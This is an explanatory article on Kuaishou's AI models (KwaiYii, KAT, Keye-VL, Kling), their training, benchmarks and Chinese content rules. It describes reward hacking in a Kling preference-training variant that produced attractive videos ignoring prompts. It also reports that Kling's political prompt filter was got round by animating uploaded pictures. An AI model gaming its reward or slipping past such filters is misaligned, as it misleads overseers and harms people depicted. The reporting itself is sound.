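# Kuaishou as an AI developer: the KwaiYii language models and the Kling video model

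## Kuaishou and its language models, from KwaiYii in 2023 to 2026

Kuaishou (快手) is a Chinese short-video and livestreaming company that also develops AI models. It is based in Beijing and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since February 2021. Its first generative models to reach the public were KwaiYii (快意), a family of large language models from August 2023. Kling (可灵), the video generator that later drew attention abroad, followed in June 2024. Since 2025 Kuaishou has also published the Keye-VL models, which interpret video, and the KAT models, which write software.

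Su Hua and Cheng Yixiao founded Kuaishou in 2011 around an app for making GIFs, and in 2013 they turned the app into a social network for short videos. Users post clips, watch livestreams and shop, and an algorithm recommends what to watch next. Its main rival is Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese counterpart to TikTok. Kuaishou first became popular for videos of rural life, and it has more of its following among older people outside the biggest cities. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and public generative AI services, holds a "golden share" in the company, a stake that comes with special rights.

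Most of Kuaishou's revenue comes from advertising, which brought in 60.3 billion of the company's 113.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion) in 2023, according to Shi (2024), in *Kuaishou’s AI Chatbot to Be as Good as ChatGPT-4 in Six Months*. Livestreaming brought in 39.1 billion, largely from virtual gifts that viewers buy for streamers, and other services, chiefly e-commerce, brought in 14.1 billion. Kuaishou's *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2023* shows an operating profit of 6.4 billion yuan in 2023, the year KwaiYii appeared, after an operating loss of 12.6 billion the year before. Revenue reached 126.9 billion yuan in 2024, according to Dolphin Research, an investor service.

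A company like this has two things that AI developers need. One is video. In the first quarter of 2024 an average of 394 million people used the app each day, for 129.5 minutes each, according to Kuaishou's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended March 31, 2024*. That multiplies out to roughly 850 million hours of viewing a day, of clips that come with speech, captions and comments. The other is computing power, along with engineers who know how to use it, because picking clips for so many people already takes very large models. In July 2024 Kuaishou (2024) put the size of its recommendation model at 10 trillion parameters. (Most parameters in a recommender typically sit in lookup tables for users and items, so the figure doesn't compare with the sizes of language models below.)

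### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It receives a passage as a sequence of word pieces, or tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, and developers quote how many there are as a rough measure of size.

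Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each next token in a very large body of text and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model has learned a lot but is awkward to use, since it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of instructions paired with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

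Preference training usually comes after that. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one in each. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those marks, and the language model is then trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the marked pairs without a reward model.

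Much of what companies call safety training happens during preference training, because raters can prefer a refusal to a dangerous answer. Companies use the same procedure when raters prefer a correct sum to a wrong one, so outsiders can infer little about safety from the fact that a company did preference training unless it also publishes what it asked the raters to prefer.

### KwaiYii in the app

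Kuaishou first gave its own business teams access to KwaiYii, through standard programming interfaces and custom projects, according to Pandaily's *Kuaishou’s Self-Developed Large-Scale Model ‘KwaiYii’ Makes Its Debut*. On 18 August 2023, it opened a beta test of a ChatGPT-like service to the public on Android phones. China requires such services to be registered with the state. The service used a 13-billion-parameter model that Kuaishou described on its GitHub page as approaching OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to TechNode (2023).

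The page gave scores for two versions, a base model and a chat model. The base model ranked first on the leaderboard of CMMLU, a multi-subject exam in Chinese, with an average of just over 61 points both with five worked examples in the prompt and with none. Kuaishou also reported that it beat other models of its size on MMLU, the English exam on which CMMLU is modeled, and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The company used human raters to evaluate the chat model, and Pandaily relayed their finding that it was close to GPT-3.5 in writing, answering factual questions and mathematics. All of these comparisons are Kuaishou's own, from the summer of 2023, and are now only of historical interest.

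Larger versions came within months. Shi reported that in March 2024 Cheng, by then chief executive, told investors that a model with 175 billion parameters was in testing and that he was confident of matching GPT-4 within six months. Kuaishou did this without a jump in research and development spending, which its accounts put at 2.84 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2024, slightly less than a year earlier. An undated summary of a post from the company's engineering account, Kuaishou Tech's *Kuaishou’s AI XiaoKuai*, lists three sizes (13, 66 and 175 billion), each in a base and a chat version. According to the summary, the largest "approaches" GPT-4, which is a weaker claim than matching it and about what Cheng had already said in March.

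Search was the main use at the start. TechNode cited observers who said that the chatbot drew on original videos from the platform to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present confidently. A second use was AI Xiaokuai, an assistant with its own personality that answers questions about videos and chats with users. Kuaishou Tech reported that it gained 10 million followers in six months. In another post, Kuaishou Tech called it an emotional companion and described a variant named KwaiYii-Role, which keeps up a persona, and a simulated user named KwaiYii-Parrot, which generates practice conversations. The aim was to keep a dialogue coherent for more than 200 turns. The broker Futu listed customer service and livestreams by digital humans among the other applications in early 2024.

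Kuaishou applied its language models to advertising, its main source of income. At a forum in July 2024, a month after Kling's debut, it presented tools built on KwaiYii that write scripts for video ads, write livestream scripts in real time, and answer customers who respond to an ad. Clients who used AI-generated ad material spent more than 20 million yuan on the peak day of June 2024, up from a little over 10 million on the peak day of the first quarter.

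### KwaiYiiMath and KwaiAgents

The most detailed account of how Kuaishou tuned a KwaiYii model is *KwaiYiiMath* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a paper on school mathematics. *KwaiYiiMath* describes how the team put the 13-billion-parameter base model through both later training steps.

For supervised fine-tuning, the team collected problems from primary school to university level. They prompted a language model to break each problem into sub-problems, then to make each sub-problem harder. Another prompt generated new problems within a limited scope, since unrestricted generation tends to produce problems with no solution. Several models then wrote multiple solutions to each problem. The team discarded any solution with a wrong final answer. They also extracted the equations and ran them through a Python interpreter, discarding any solution with a faulty step, because two errors can cancel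 and still give the right answer. They added 300,000 ordinary conversations to the training data so that the model would keep its conversational ability.

For preference training, annotators sorted several answers to each question into good and bad. The reward model trained on this data picked the better of two answers in 77.3 percent of English test cases and 78.5 percent of Chinese ones. The better of two public reward models scored 63.8 and 65.8 percent, and guessing would score 50. The team tried both RLHF and DPO and reported the best result.

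They tested on three sets. GSM8k has 1,319 test problems in English at grade-school level, and CMath has about 1,700 from Chinese elementary schools. KMath is Kuaishou's own set of 188 Chinese questions, and there human annotators also checked the reasoning. The scores, in percent correct, were these:

| Model | GSM8k | CMath | KMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| KwaiYiiMath, supervised fine-tuning only | 72.33 | 85.33 | 73.40 |
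| KwaiYiiMath, with preference training | 73.31 | 85.83 | 74.47 |
| ChatGPT | 74.90 | 73.83 | 59.57 |
| GPT-4 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 75.00 |

With preference training, the model solved only 13 more of the 1,319 problems on GSM8k and two more of the 188 on KMath. GPT-4 is one question ahead on KMath in the paper's table, although Fu and colleagues write that their model surpassed it. On GSM8k, where outside comparisons were easiest, the model led MetaMath, an open model of the same size, by about one point. When three irrelevant facts were added to CMath problems, accuracy fell by nearly 50 percent. The team attributed the drop to training questions that contained no irrelevant information.

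The body of the paper contains no safety tests. The team call their second step "human preferences alignment" and speak of alignment with human values, but they measured arithmetic. To make the reward model generalise better, they added a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people had compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also rescaled the reward model's scores to counter reward hacking, where a model finds answers that score well without being good. It is understandable that they didn't test how a school-maths model handles requests for weapons. A more important omission is that, according to a footnote, they left out the alignment criteria and the details of how they collected human feedback "for brevity". Kuaishou was also using preference training on its general KwaiYii models, and for a companion chatbot those criteria are most of what an outsider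 would want to know.

Two months later, Pan, Zhai and colleagues (2023) published *KwaiAgents*, a paper on agents, which are programs in which a language model plans steps and calls tools such as web search. Their system looks things up on the web, in Wikipedia and in Kuaipedia, an encyclopaedia that links topics to short videos. So that small models could run the system well, they had GPT-4 write and answer thousands of different agent prompts, then fine-tuned two small models on the results. They used Baichuan2-13B and Alibaba's Qwen-7B rather than KwaiYii, and released the tuned models with training data, a benchmark and a reduced version of the code.

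Human annotators then graded answers to about 200 factual questions in Chinese, many of which depended on the current date. An answer passed if its core was right and at most 10 percent of the supporting detail was wrong. Within the Kuaishou system, tuning raised Baichuan2's pass rate from 58.7 to 74.1 percent. GPT-3.5 reached 64.2 percent and GPT-4 reached 83.6, so Pan and colleagues were generous in calling the small models "comparable to GPT-4" in their conclusion. They took misinformation seriously as a problem of accuracy, and their benchmark includes cases where retrieved information conflicts with the question. The main text includes no tests of how the agent handles harmful requests or web pages containing hostile instructions for it.

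### Keye-VL and KAT

Kuaishou still called its language model KwaiYii at the July 2024 forum. The models its teams have published since 2025 have other names, and it is unclear whether the app still uses the KwaiYii name. Kuaishou has continued general language-model research. In June 2026 its language-model team released GoLongRL, a method for improving how models handle very long texts, with open code and 22,965 training examples, as the trade site ChinaTechNews reported in *Kuaishou Open-Sources GoLongRL, Overcoming Artificial Intelligence Bottlenecks in Long-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

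Keye-VL is the line closest to the company's core business. It takes text, images and video as input and answers in text, so it can summarise a clip or explain the joke in it. The first version, with 8 billion parameters and more than 600 billion tokens of training data, came out on 26 June 2025, according to Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL* (2025). The Keye team also built and released a benchmark of short-video tasks to test it. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the model an average of 68.03 percent on this benchmark, against 57.62 percent for the runner-up, MiMo-VL 7B-RL. That lead is large, but Kuaishou designed the test around its own kind of video, where its model should do best.

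Version 1.5 followed in September 2025. Its main idea is slow-fast encoding, which uses high resolution for frames where the picture changes a lot, and low resolution but more frames for static stretches. The model has a context window of 128,000 tokens, and its training includes preference alignment. Owning a video platform helped Kuaishou supply training data. According to *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the team combined open datasets with a large stock of in-house video, transcribed the speech with tools such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, and used public models to write captions. They also added exercises such as picking which of several candidate videos belongs with a given group.

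*Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the latest version, from June 2026. It cites a paper on using vision-language models to moderate a short-video platform, another obvious use for a model that understands clips.

The KAT models come from Kuaishou's software-engineering group. Some can be downloaded from Kwaipilot's *Agentic Models for Software Engineering* page, including KAT-Dev in sizes of about 33 and 73 billion parameters. An early KAT model, described in Kwaipilot's *KAT V1 40B* (2025), was trained with a method called AutoThink to decide whether a question needs long reasoning or a quick reply. In October 2025 the group turned to programming agents with KAT-Coder, with the stated aim of creating "fully autonomous software collaborators". *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) describes four training stages: extra training on software material and reasoning traces, supervised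 fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning, and a final round of reinforcement learning to adapt the model to the tools it uses in deployment.

The second version of KAT-Coder, described in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026, and version 2.5 followed in July. According to 中金在线's *KAT-Coder-Pro V2.5正式发布* (2026), developers had been asking whether they could give the model a complete issue (a written bug report or feature request) and let it work through the code by itself.

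*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), by the KwaiKAT team, treats a shortage of good practice material as a bigger constraint than model size. The team's AutoBuilder tool rebuilds real software projects inside sealed test environments and checks each task in two ways. Some tests must fail before the repair and pass after it, to show that the repair had an effect. Others must pass both before and after, to show that it broke nothing else. The model can then practise on thousands of automatically graded tasks. The team tested the model on six benchmarks and report that it ranked first on PinchBench, a test of tool use, and second to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on work across whole code repositories. These rankings are based on tasks completed, and the abstract gives no results for how the agent handles malicious instructions or commands that would delete something it should leave alone.

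## How Kling works, from the first model in June 2024 to version 4.0

OpenAI showed Sora, a model that generates video from a written description, in February 2024 but didn't release it to the public until December. Kuaishou launched Kling in June and let people outside the company use it. That made Kling easier to judge, because users could try their own prompts and see where it failed, while the public had mostly seen Sora through clips OpenAI chose to publish. Runway's Gen-3 and Luma's video generator, also open to outside users, date from the same month as Kling.

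Kuaishou advertised videos of up to two minutes at 1080p, but in July 2024 users were getting five-second clips at 720p, which they could extend. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), a paper partly from Kuaishou's Kling team, lists its Kling 1.0 clips at 384 by 672 pixels, a little over a quarter as many as in a 720p frame. These clips may have been made at a lower setting than the one users had. The paper's clips from version 1.5, dated September 2024, are close to 720p.

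The service probably falls short of the advertisement because the cost of generating a video with these models rises steeply with its length.

### How a diffusion model makes a video

Kling is a diffusion model, which makes a video by removing noise from random data in repeated steps. Developers train such a model by spoiling real videos. They mix a video with random noise, give the mixture to a neural network along with a description of the video, and train the network to predict how to undo the damage. In the variant that Liu and colleagues use, rectified flow, the mixture is

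$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

where $x_0$ is the real video, $x_1$ is pure noise and $t$ is the share of noise, from 0 to 1. The network has to predict the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, the direction that leads from the video to the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the true velocity.

To generate a video, the program starts from pure noise. It has the network predict the velocity, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this until $t$ reaches 0. There is no original to recover this time, so the predictions steer the noise towards a video that fits the description. Early steps mostly settle the layout, and later ones fill in detail.

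Doing this on raw pixels would take a lot of computation. A five-second clip at 720p and 24 frames per second contains about 332 million numbers (120 frames of 921,600 pixels, with three colour values each). A separate network, the autoencoder, therefore learns to compress a video into a much smaller array and reconstruct it. Open video models commonly shrink height and width eightfold and length fourfold, and keep 16 numbers at each remaining position. That would leave about 7 million numbers, 48 times fewer. The diffusion model works only on the compressed form, and the autoencoder converts the result back into frames.

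In a diffusion transformer, the network that removes the noise is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It cuts the compressed video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture over a short stretch of time, and treats them as tokens. A mechanism called attention lets each token use information from all the others, which helps keep a face consistent from the first frame to the last. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) describes Kling as a "3D diffusion transformer"; the three dimensions are height, width and time.

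The computation required for full attention grows with the number of pairs of tokens. A two-minute video has 24 times as many tokens as a five-second one and 576 times as many pairs. Developers have ways of reducing this computation, but it could still explain why a company would demonstrate two-minute videos and offer users five-second ones.

### The Kling-Omni system

Kuaishou (2025) unveiled Kling O1, a model that both generates and edits video, on 1 December 2025. The technology site The Decoder noted at the launch that the company had shared few details of the model's architecture. Chen, Ci and colleagues (2025) published many of those details on 18 December in *Kling-Omni Technical Report*. Kling-Omni handles tasks that had needed separate models. For example, a user can supply a photo of a person, a clip with a camera movement and a sentence describing how to combine them.

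The input first goes to the prompt enhancer, a language model that can also interpret images and video. It infers what the user probably wants and rewrites the request in the detailed style of the captions used in training. This helps because people tend to write short prompts, and a video model does better with text like that in its training data.

The generator, a diffusion transformer, then produces the video in compressed form. It places text and visual input in one shared space, so the word "jacket" and the part of a photo that shows the jacket can influence each other directly. This matters most for requests that refer to several images, where the model has to match each face with the right clothes.

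A super-resolution stage adds fine detail to the generator's output. It also receives the user's original references, so it can, for example, copy a fabric's texture from a photo instead of generating a new one. Splitting the work between two stages saves computation because the generator can determine the content and motion using fewer tokens.

### Training the generator

Real footage rarely comes with editing instructions, so the team had to construct much of the training data. They searched the internet for images and videos that share a subject, and used Kuaishou's own editing and video-understanding models to produce more examples. For some of these, they started with a real video and derived reference inputs that could have led to it, so that the model would learn motion from real footage rather than from another model's output.

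Filters removed duplicates, sexual material, blurred or jittery footage, abrupt cuts and clips in which little happens. Further checks tested whether captions and reference images matched the video and whether a person stayed recognisably the same throughout. Pretraining on the large dataset taught the generator how words, images and motion relate. It was then fine-tuned on more carefully chosen examples, including examples of editing and of combining references.

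Preference training comes next, and here the team used direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the two methods that Kuaishou had tried on its maths model in 2023. For a video model, the method compares prediction errors. Let $e^w$ be the squared error in predicting the velocity for the video that raters preferred, and $e^l$ the same error for the video they rejected. The subscript $\theta$ marks the model in training and "ref" marks a frozen copy from before preference training. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, the loss is

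$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\left[(e^w_\theta - e^w_{\text{ref}}) - (e^l_\theta - e^l_{\text{ref}})\right]\right)\right]$$

The first difference in the brackets shows how much worse the model predicts the preferred video than the frozen copy does. The second shows the same for the rejected video. If training lowers the first error from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises the second from 0.50 to 0.52, the expression in brackets equals −0.07, the minus sign in front makes this positive, and the loss falls. The function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which acts as the probability that the model ranks the pair as the raters did. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the frozen copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many pairs and noise levels.

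Chen and colleagues preferred DPO to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, because DPO needs less computation. In GRPO, the model generates several outputs for each prompt during training and is rewarded for those that score above the group's average. A diffusion model has to run through all its steps to generate each output. DPO uses existing videos, so the program only has to add noise to them and compare the two networks' predictions. However, a fixed set of comparisons can go out of date as the model improves.

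Finally, the team used distillation, which trains a model to reproduce in a few large steps what the original does in many small ones. This cut the number of network evaluations per video from 150 to 10, so the same chips could do this part of the work for 15 times as many videos in the same time. The total saving is smaller because the prompt enhancer and the autoencoder still have to run.

### What the raters compared

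Liu and colleagues describe more fully how to collect preferences about video. They trained an internal research model rather than Kling, so their results apply to the method, not to Kling's performance. They gathered prompts in eight categories, such as animals, food and people, and kept 16,000 after discarding repetitive, irrelevant and unsafe ones. Twelve models, including Kling 1.0 and 1.5, produced 108,000 videos from these prompts, and professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of the videos.

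For each pair of videos, the annotators recorded which looked better, which had better motion and which matched the prompt better, with ties allowed. These criteria all concern quality rather than harm, so "human preferences" here almost certainly has nothing to do with refusing dangerous requests. This account is more open than the paper by Kuaishou's maths team, which left out its annotation criteria.

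The team used these labels to train a reward model based on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from Alibaba. On the team's own benchmark of modern videos, the reward model agreed with the human choice in 73.6 percent of pairs without a tie, compared with 67.6 percent for the best earlier reward model and about 50 percent for guessing. The team arranged the input so that the scores for looks and motion depend only on the video. Otherwise, the same clip could get a different score for looks when it came with a different prompt.

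They then used the reward model to relabel the training pairs and applied DPO. On one set of prompts, the tuned model beat the untuned version in 91 percent of comparisons on visual quality, 81 percent on motion and 68 percent on matching the prompt. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged these comparisons, which partly explains the high figures. Human evaluators also favoured the tuned model. On VBench, an automatic benchmark, the total score rose only from 83.19 to 83.41.

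In an earlier variant of the method, the team followed the mathematical derivation, which makes $\beta$ shrink as the noise increases. The win rate for matching the prompt fell to 28 percent, while looks and motion scored 88 and 91. The model had learned to make attractive videos that ignored the request, a case of reward hacking. Keeping $\beta$ constant fixed this. Too much training still damaged the videos, so the team limited training to a small set of added parameters. The loss formula may contribute to the damage, because the loss also falls when the model gets worse at both the preferred and the rejected video, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one.

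### How good Kling-Omni was

To evaluate Kling-Omni, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 500 cases, covering subjects from people to props and uses from professional film to online advertising. In a double-blind test, domain experts and annotators compared Kling-Omni's videos side by side with those of Google's Veo 3.1 for videos based on reference images and Runway's Aleph for editing, marking Kling-Omni's as better, comparable or worse. Kling-Omni was rated higher on every criterion, including motion, following the prompt and keeping a person's identity stable.

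Kling's launch release for O1, carried by the financial site Barchart, reports that O1 had a "win ratio" of 247 percent against Veo 3.1 Fast and 230 percent against Aleph in an internal blind test of the same two tasks. If that means wins divided by losses, O1 won about five comparisons for every two it lost to Veo 3.1 Fast. The Decoder reported that evaluators preferred O1 to Aleph "in 230 percent of cases", which can't be right. Veo 3.1 Fast is Google's quicker, cheaper variant of Veo 3.1, but the technical report mentions only Veo 3.1. If the release and the technical report describe the same test, the win over Google is less impressive than the technical report makes it sound.

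Kuaishou also built the benchmark, set the criteria and chose the competing models. It compared its model with only one competitor in each task, and neither came from ByteDance or Alibaba, Kuaishou's main Chinese rivals in video.

Kling also scored higher in outside tests of editing, though some of its leads were small. In March 2026 results listed by Wizwand's *Video Editing on RefVIE-Bench*, Kling-O1 scored 3.99 overall and Runway's Aleph 3.29. Kling was far ahead on keeping identities consistent, at 4.75 to 3.79, but only slightly ahead on video quality, at 2.75 to 2.58. For restyling a video, Wizwand's *Video Editing on VIE-Bench Style Tone Change* gives Kling-Omni an average of 9.34 and Runway 9.13.

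By September 2026 Google had a stronger competitor to Kling. *OmniVBench* (2026), a benchmark for making videos from references, gives Gemini Omni 70.76 overall and Kling 3.0 Omni 68.59. Kling led in four of the seven categories, including motion and combining several references. Its lower style score, 55.90 against Gemini's 69.24, accounts for 1.9 points of the 2.2-point overall gap.

### Later versions and rankings

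The early updates mainly improved the picture and gave users more control. *Can You Count to Nine?* (2025), a test of whether video models can count, lists versions 1.0, 1.5 and 1.6, with a standard and a high-quality mode and an option to specify what should not appear in the video. Version 2.5 Turbo, from September 2025, made five- or ten-second clips at up to 1080p.

It also ranked first in the video arena run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, where users choose between two videos without knowing which models made them. According to a Kling release carried by Barchart (2025), it led in both text-to-video and image-to-video on 2 October 2025, ahead of Google's Veo 3. This is better evidence of general appeal than Kuaishou's own test, because Kuaishou chose neither the voters nor the competing models. The arena turns votes into Elo scores, and on the usual scale a 100-point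 lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

Version 2.6, released in December 2025, generated sound together with the picture. Creators using earlier versions had to add speech and effects afterwards and match them to the lips and movements on screen. Version 3.0 followed on 4 February 2026 with clips of up to 15 seconds. According to Kling AI's *Everything You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni* (2026), the 3.0 Omni model has a feature named AI Director that arranges camera cuts automatically, so one clip can contain several shots. In *AI video supertest*, the blogger dantaylorwatt asked 15 models for a scene of three men discussing the weather. Six couldn't generate sound, and Kling 3.0 and Veo 3.1 handled the conversation best.

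Kling 3.0 also led the Artificial Analysis ranking for text-to-video without sound, with 1248 points, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated). By then Kling had outlasted Sora, the model people first compared it with, which OpenAI closed early in 2026, as 铑科技 recounts in *面对Seedance 2.5的野心，可灵如何选择应对？* (2026).

ByteDance's Seedance then became the leading model. Version 2.5, which went online in July 2026, offered 30-second clips and accepted up to 50 reference items. Kling 4.0 matched that clip length three months later. Kuaishou announced it on 28 September, gave some subscribers a faster and cheaper Flash version, and opened the full model on 15 October. It accepts up to 15 reference items and up to ten keyframes, which are images that fix what the video should show at chosen moments. Users can extend a clip repeatedly, up to two minutes,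 according to 杨宸 in *快手可灵发布Kling 4.0*. Kuaishou had advertised two-minute videos in June 2024, but reaching that length still takes more than one generation.

In *可灵4.0深夜上线，支持30秒一镜到底，熟悉的可灵回来了*, the reviewer 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) found motion in Kling 4.0 clearly better than in the previous version, especially in complicated fights. In a chase scene, a cardboard box crumpled when a man fell onto it. The same prompt could still give a good or bad result by chance.

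Most of what 4.0 added is now common among its rivals. In November 2026, gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) described sound as a basic expectation and 15 to 30 seconds as the standard length. The site's October article, *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026), judged Kling 4.0 competitive with Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 but not clearly ahead of them.

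Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place in two rankings on Arena, another blind-voting site, on 5 November, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Seedance 2.0 and 2.5 in sixth and seventh place and Wan 3.0 in eighth in Arena's video ranking for 9 to 15 November, and its summary of the leading Chinese video models doesn't mention Kling. The omission is weak evidence against version 4.0, which was a month old, because Arena ranks a new model only after it has collected enough votes. Positions also change quickly. Wan 3.0 entered the same ranking in the top three at the start of September, according to IT之家, and dropped to eighth within ten weeks.

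## What Kling and Kuaishou block and label under Chinese rules, 2023 to 2026

Kling falls under three sets of rules from Chinese regulators, who are mainly concerned with what a clip shows and whether viewers can tell that it is AI-made.

The oldest, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023, almost a year and a half before Kling's release. It is usually called the deep synthesis provisions in English. Deep synthesis means generating or altering text, sound, images or video with methods such as deep learning. Providers must verify users' identities, review users' inputs and the system's outputs, keep logs, and clearly label anything that could mislead the public. They must also keep to the "correct political direction", and neither they nor their users may make or spread fake news.

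The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in China and exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that the law forbids, including terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, false information and incitement to subvert state power. Other clauses deal with discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and people's rights to their own image. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities.

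Since 1 September 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) have required AI-generated content to carry a visible label and hidden data in the file. A national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect the same day and specifies what both must contain.

### One clip from prompt to upload

If someone in China gives Kling a photo of a friend and asks for a clip of her dancing, Kuaishou must first verify the user's identity, for example through a mobile phone number. It must then review the photo and the prompt, using software or people. Because the service edits a real person's face, the deep synthesis provisions also require Kuaishou to remind the user to tell the friend and get her separate consent, though they don't require it to check that she agreed.

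Kuaishou must also review the clip Kling generates, and then label it. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) requires text at an edge or corner of the opening picture, stating that AI generated or synthesised the content. The text must stay on screen for at least two seconds and be at least 5 percent as tall as the picture's shortest side is long, which is 54 pixels in a 1080p video. Labels in the middle and at the end are optional, so a 30-second clip from Kling 4.0 could run for 28 seconds with no label in the picture. The labelling measures also require a notice around the video player, but a downloaded file doesn't include it.

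The hidden label is short text in the file's metadata, under a field named "AIGC". It identifies the clip as AI-made and includes the name or code of the company whose service made it, along with a unique number for the clip. Regulators encourage digital watermarks, which are embedded in the picture, but the standard doesn't require them.

If the user downloads the clip, the visible label normally has to come with it. Kuaishou may provide a copy without the label if the user asks for one, as long as the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labeling it and Kuaishou keeps a record for at least six months. This exception covers only the visible label.

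When the user posts the clip on the Kuaishou app, Kuaishou also takes on a platform's duties. The user has to declare that the clip is AI-made, and Kuaishou has to check the metadata. If the hidden label is there, Kuaishou adds a notice that the clip is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user has declared the clip AI-made, the notice says it may be AI-generated. If both are missing but Kuaishou detects signs of AI, it marks the clip as suspected AI content. Kuaishou also adds its own name and a second number to the metadata, so that investigators can trace where the clip came from and where it spread.

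Detection through the hidden label should work well for a Kling clip posted on Kuaishou, since the same company writes and reads the label. It works less well when someone records the screen or converts the file, which can remove the metadata, or uses a foreign generator that never added the Chinese label.

### Registration

The interim measures also require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies from the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau, explains that a model's developer applies through the provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the CAC. The CAC then publishes a registration number. Services that only call a registered model through an interface follow a separate procedure.

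By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Another 48 registered in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

It is unclear when KwaiYii and Kling completed registration. KwaiYii's public beta, which TechNode dates to 18 August 2023, opened three days after the interim measures took effect. The timing suggests that Kuaishou waited for the rules, but not that it had finished registering by then.

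Officials test models before approving them. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a Financial Times report from July 2024 on a mandatory review of whether language models "embody core socialist values". The report named ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI among the companies taking part.

The regulator can get information about a model that the public can't. The interim measures require providers to give data labellers clear and specific rules, and to explain those rules and the source and size of the training data to inspectors on request. Kuaishou's maths team didn't publish its annotation criteria, but the CAC could ask for the criteria behind any KwaiYii model that the company offers to the public. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

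### Kling's prompt filter

In late July 2024 Kuaishou opened Kling to users worldwide, with separate sites in Chinese and English. The news site TechCrunch tried some political prompts that week. According to Digital Trends' *This new AI video generator just completely outdid Sora* (2024), requests for "Democracy in China", "Chinese President Xi Jinping walking down the street" and the Tiananmen Square protests all produced a vague error message. Users could still animate uploaded pictures of the same subjects if the prompt didn't name them.

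Digital Watch's *China’s new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship* says the censorship happens at the prompt level, and the results support that. If Kuaishou had checked the finished videos for these subjects, or trained the model to avoid them, the animated pictures should have failed too. A video of Xi walking down the street needn't break any rule, so the filter was probably reacting to his name. Such a filter also appears to have fallen short of the deep synthesis provisions, which call for review of all input and of the results.

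The refusals seem to have also applied to foreign users, although the interim measures only cover services for the public in China. Using one filter for everyone is simpler and avoids the risk that a forbidden clip made abroad will circulate in China.

This test of the first Kling model was informal and is more than two years old. The prompt enhancer that came with Kling-Omni in December 2025 processes uploaded pictures along with the prompt, so it would be an obvious place to check the pictures, but Chen and colleagues describe it only as a way to improve videos.

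Whether Kling checks pictures matters even more for private individuals than for politicians, because a company can put Xi's name on a list but can't list everyone whose former partner might upload a photo. In a 404 Media article on nonconsensual pornography and Chinese video generators, Hany Farid, a UC Berkeley professor who studies synthetic media, called for safeguards against both prompting and creating such videos, and described filters on output as "relatively standard now". These filters would protect the friend in the dancing example better than a reminder to ask her, because someone who wants to humiliate her will ignore the reminder.

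Rules for children also rely on users' honesty. The interim measures require providers to prevent minors from becoming overly dependent on generative AI. Kuaishou's *快手万擎大模型平台服务协议* (2025), the terms of its model platform for businesses, requires users under 18 to get a guardian's consent. These aren't Kling's own terms, and such a clause does little unless the company also checks users' ages.

### KuaiMod

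Kuaishou has published far more about how it moderates videos that users upload. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KuaiMod, which judges videos with a vision-language model, a language model that can also interpret images. Platforms usually write detailed rules and have reviewers apply them, which the paper compares to civil law. KuaiMod works more like common law because it learns from decided cases, so the team can teach it about a new kind of violation by adding examples.

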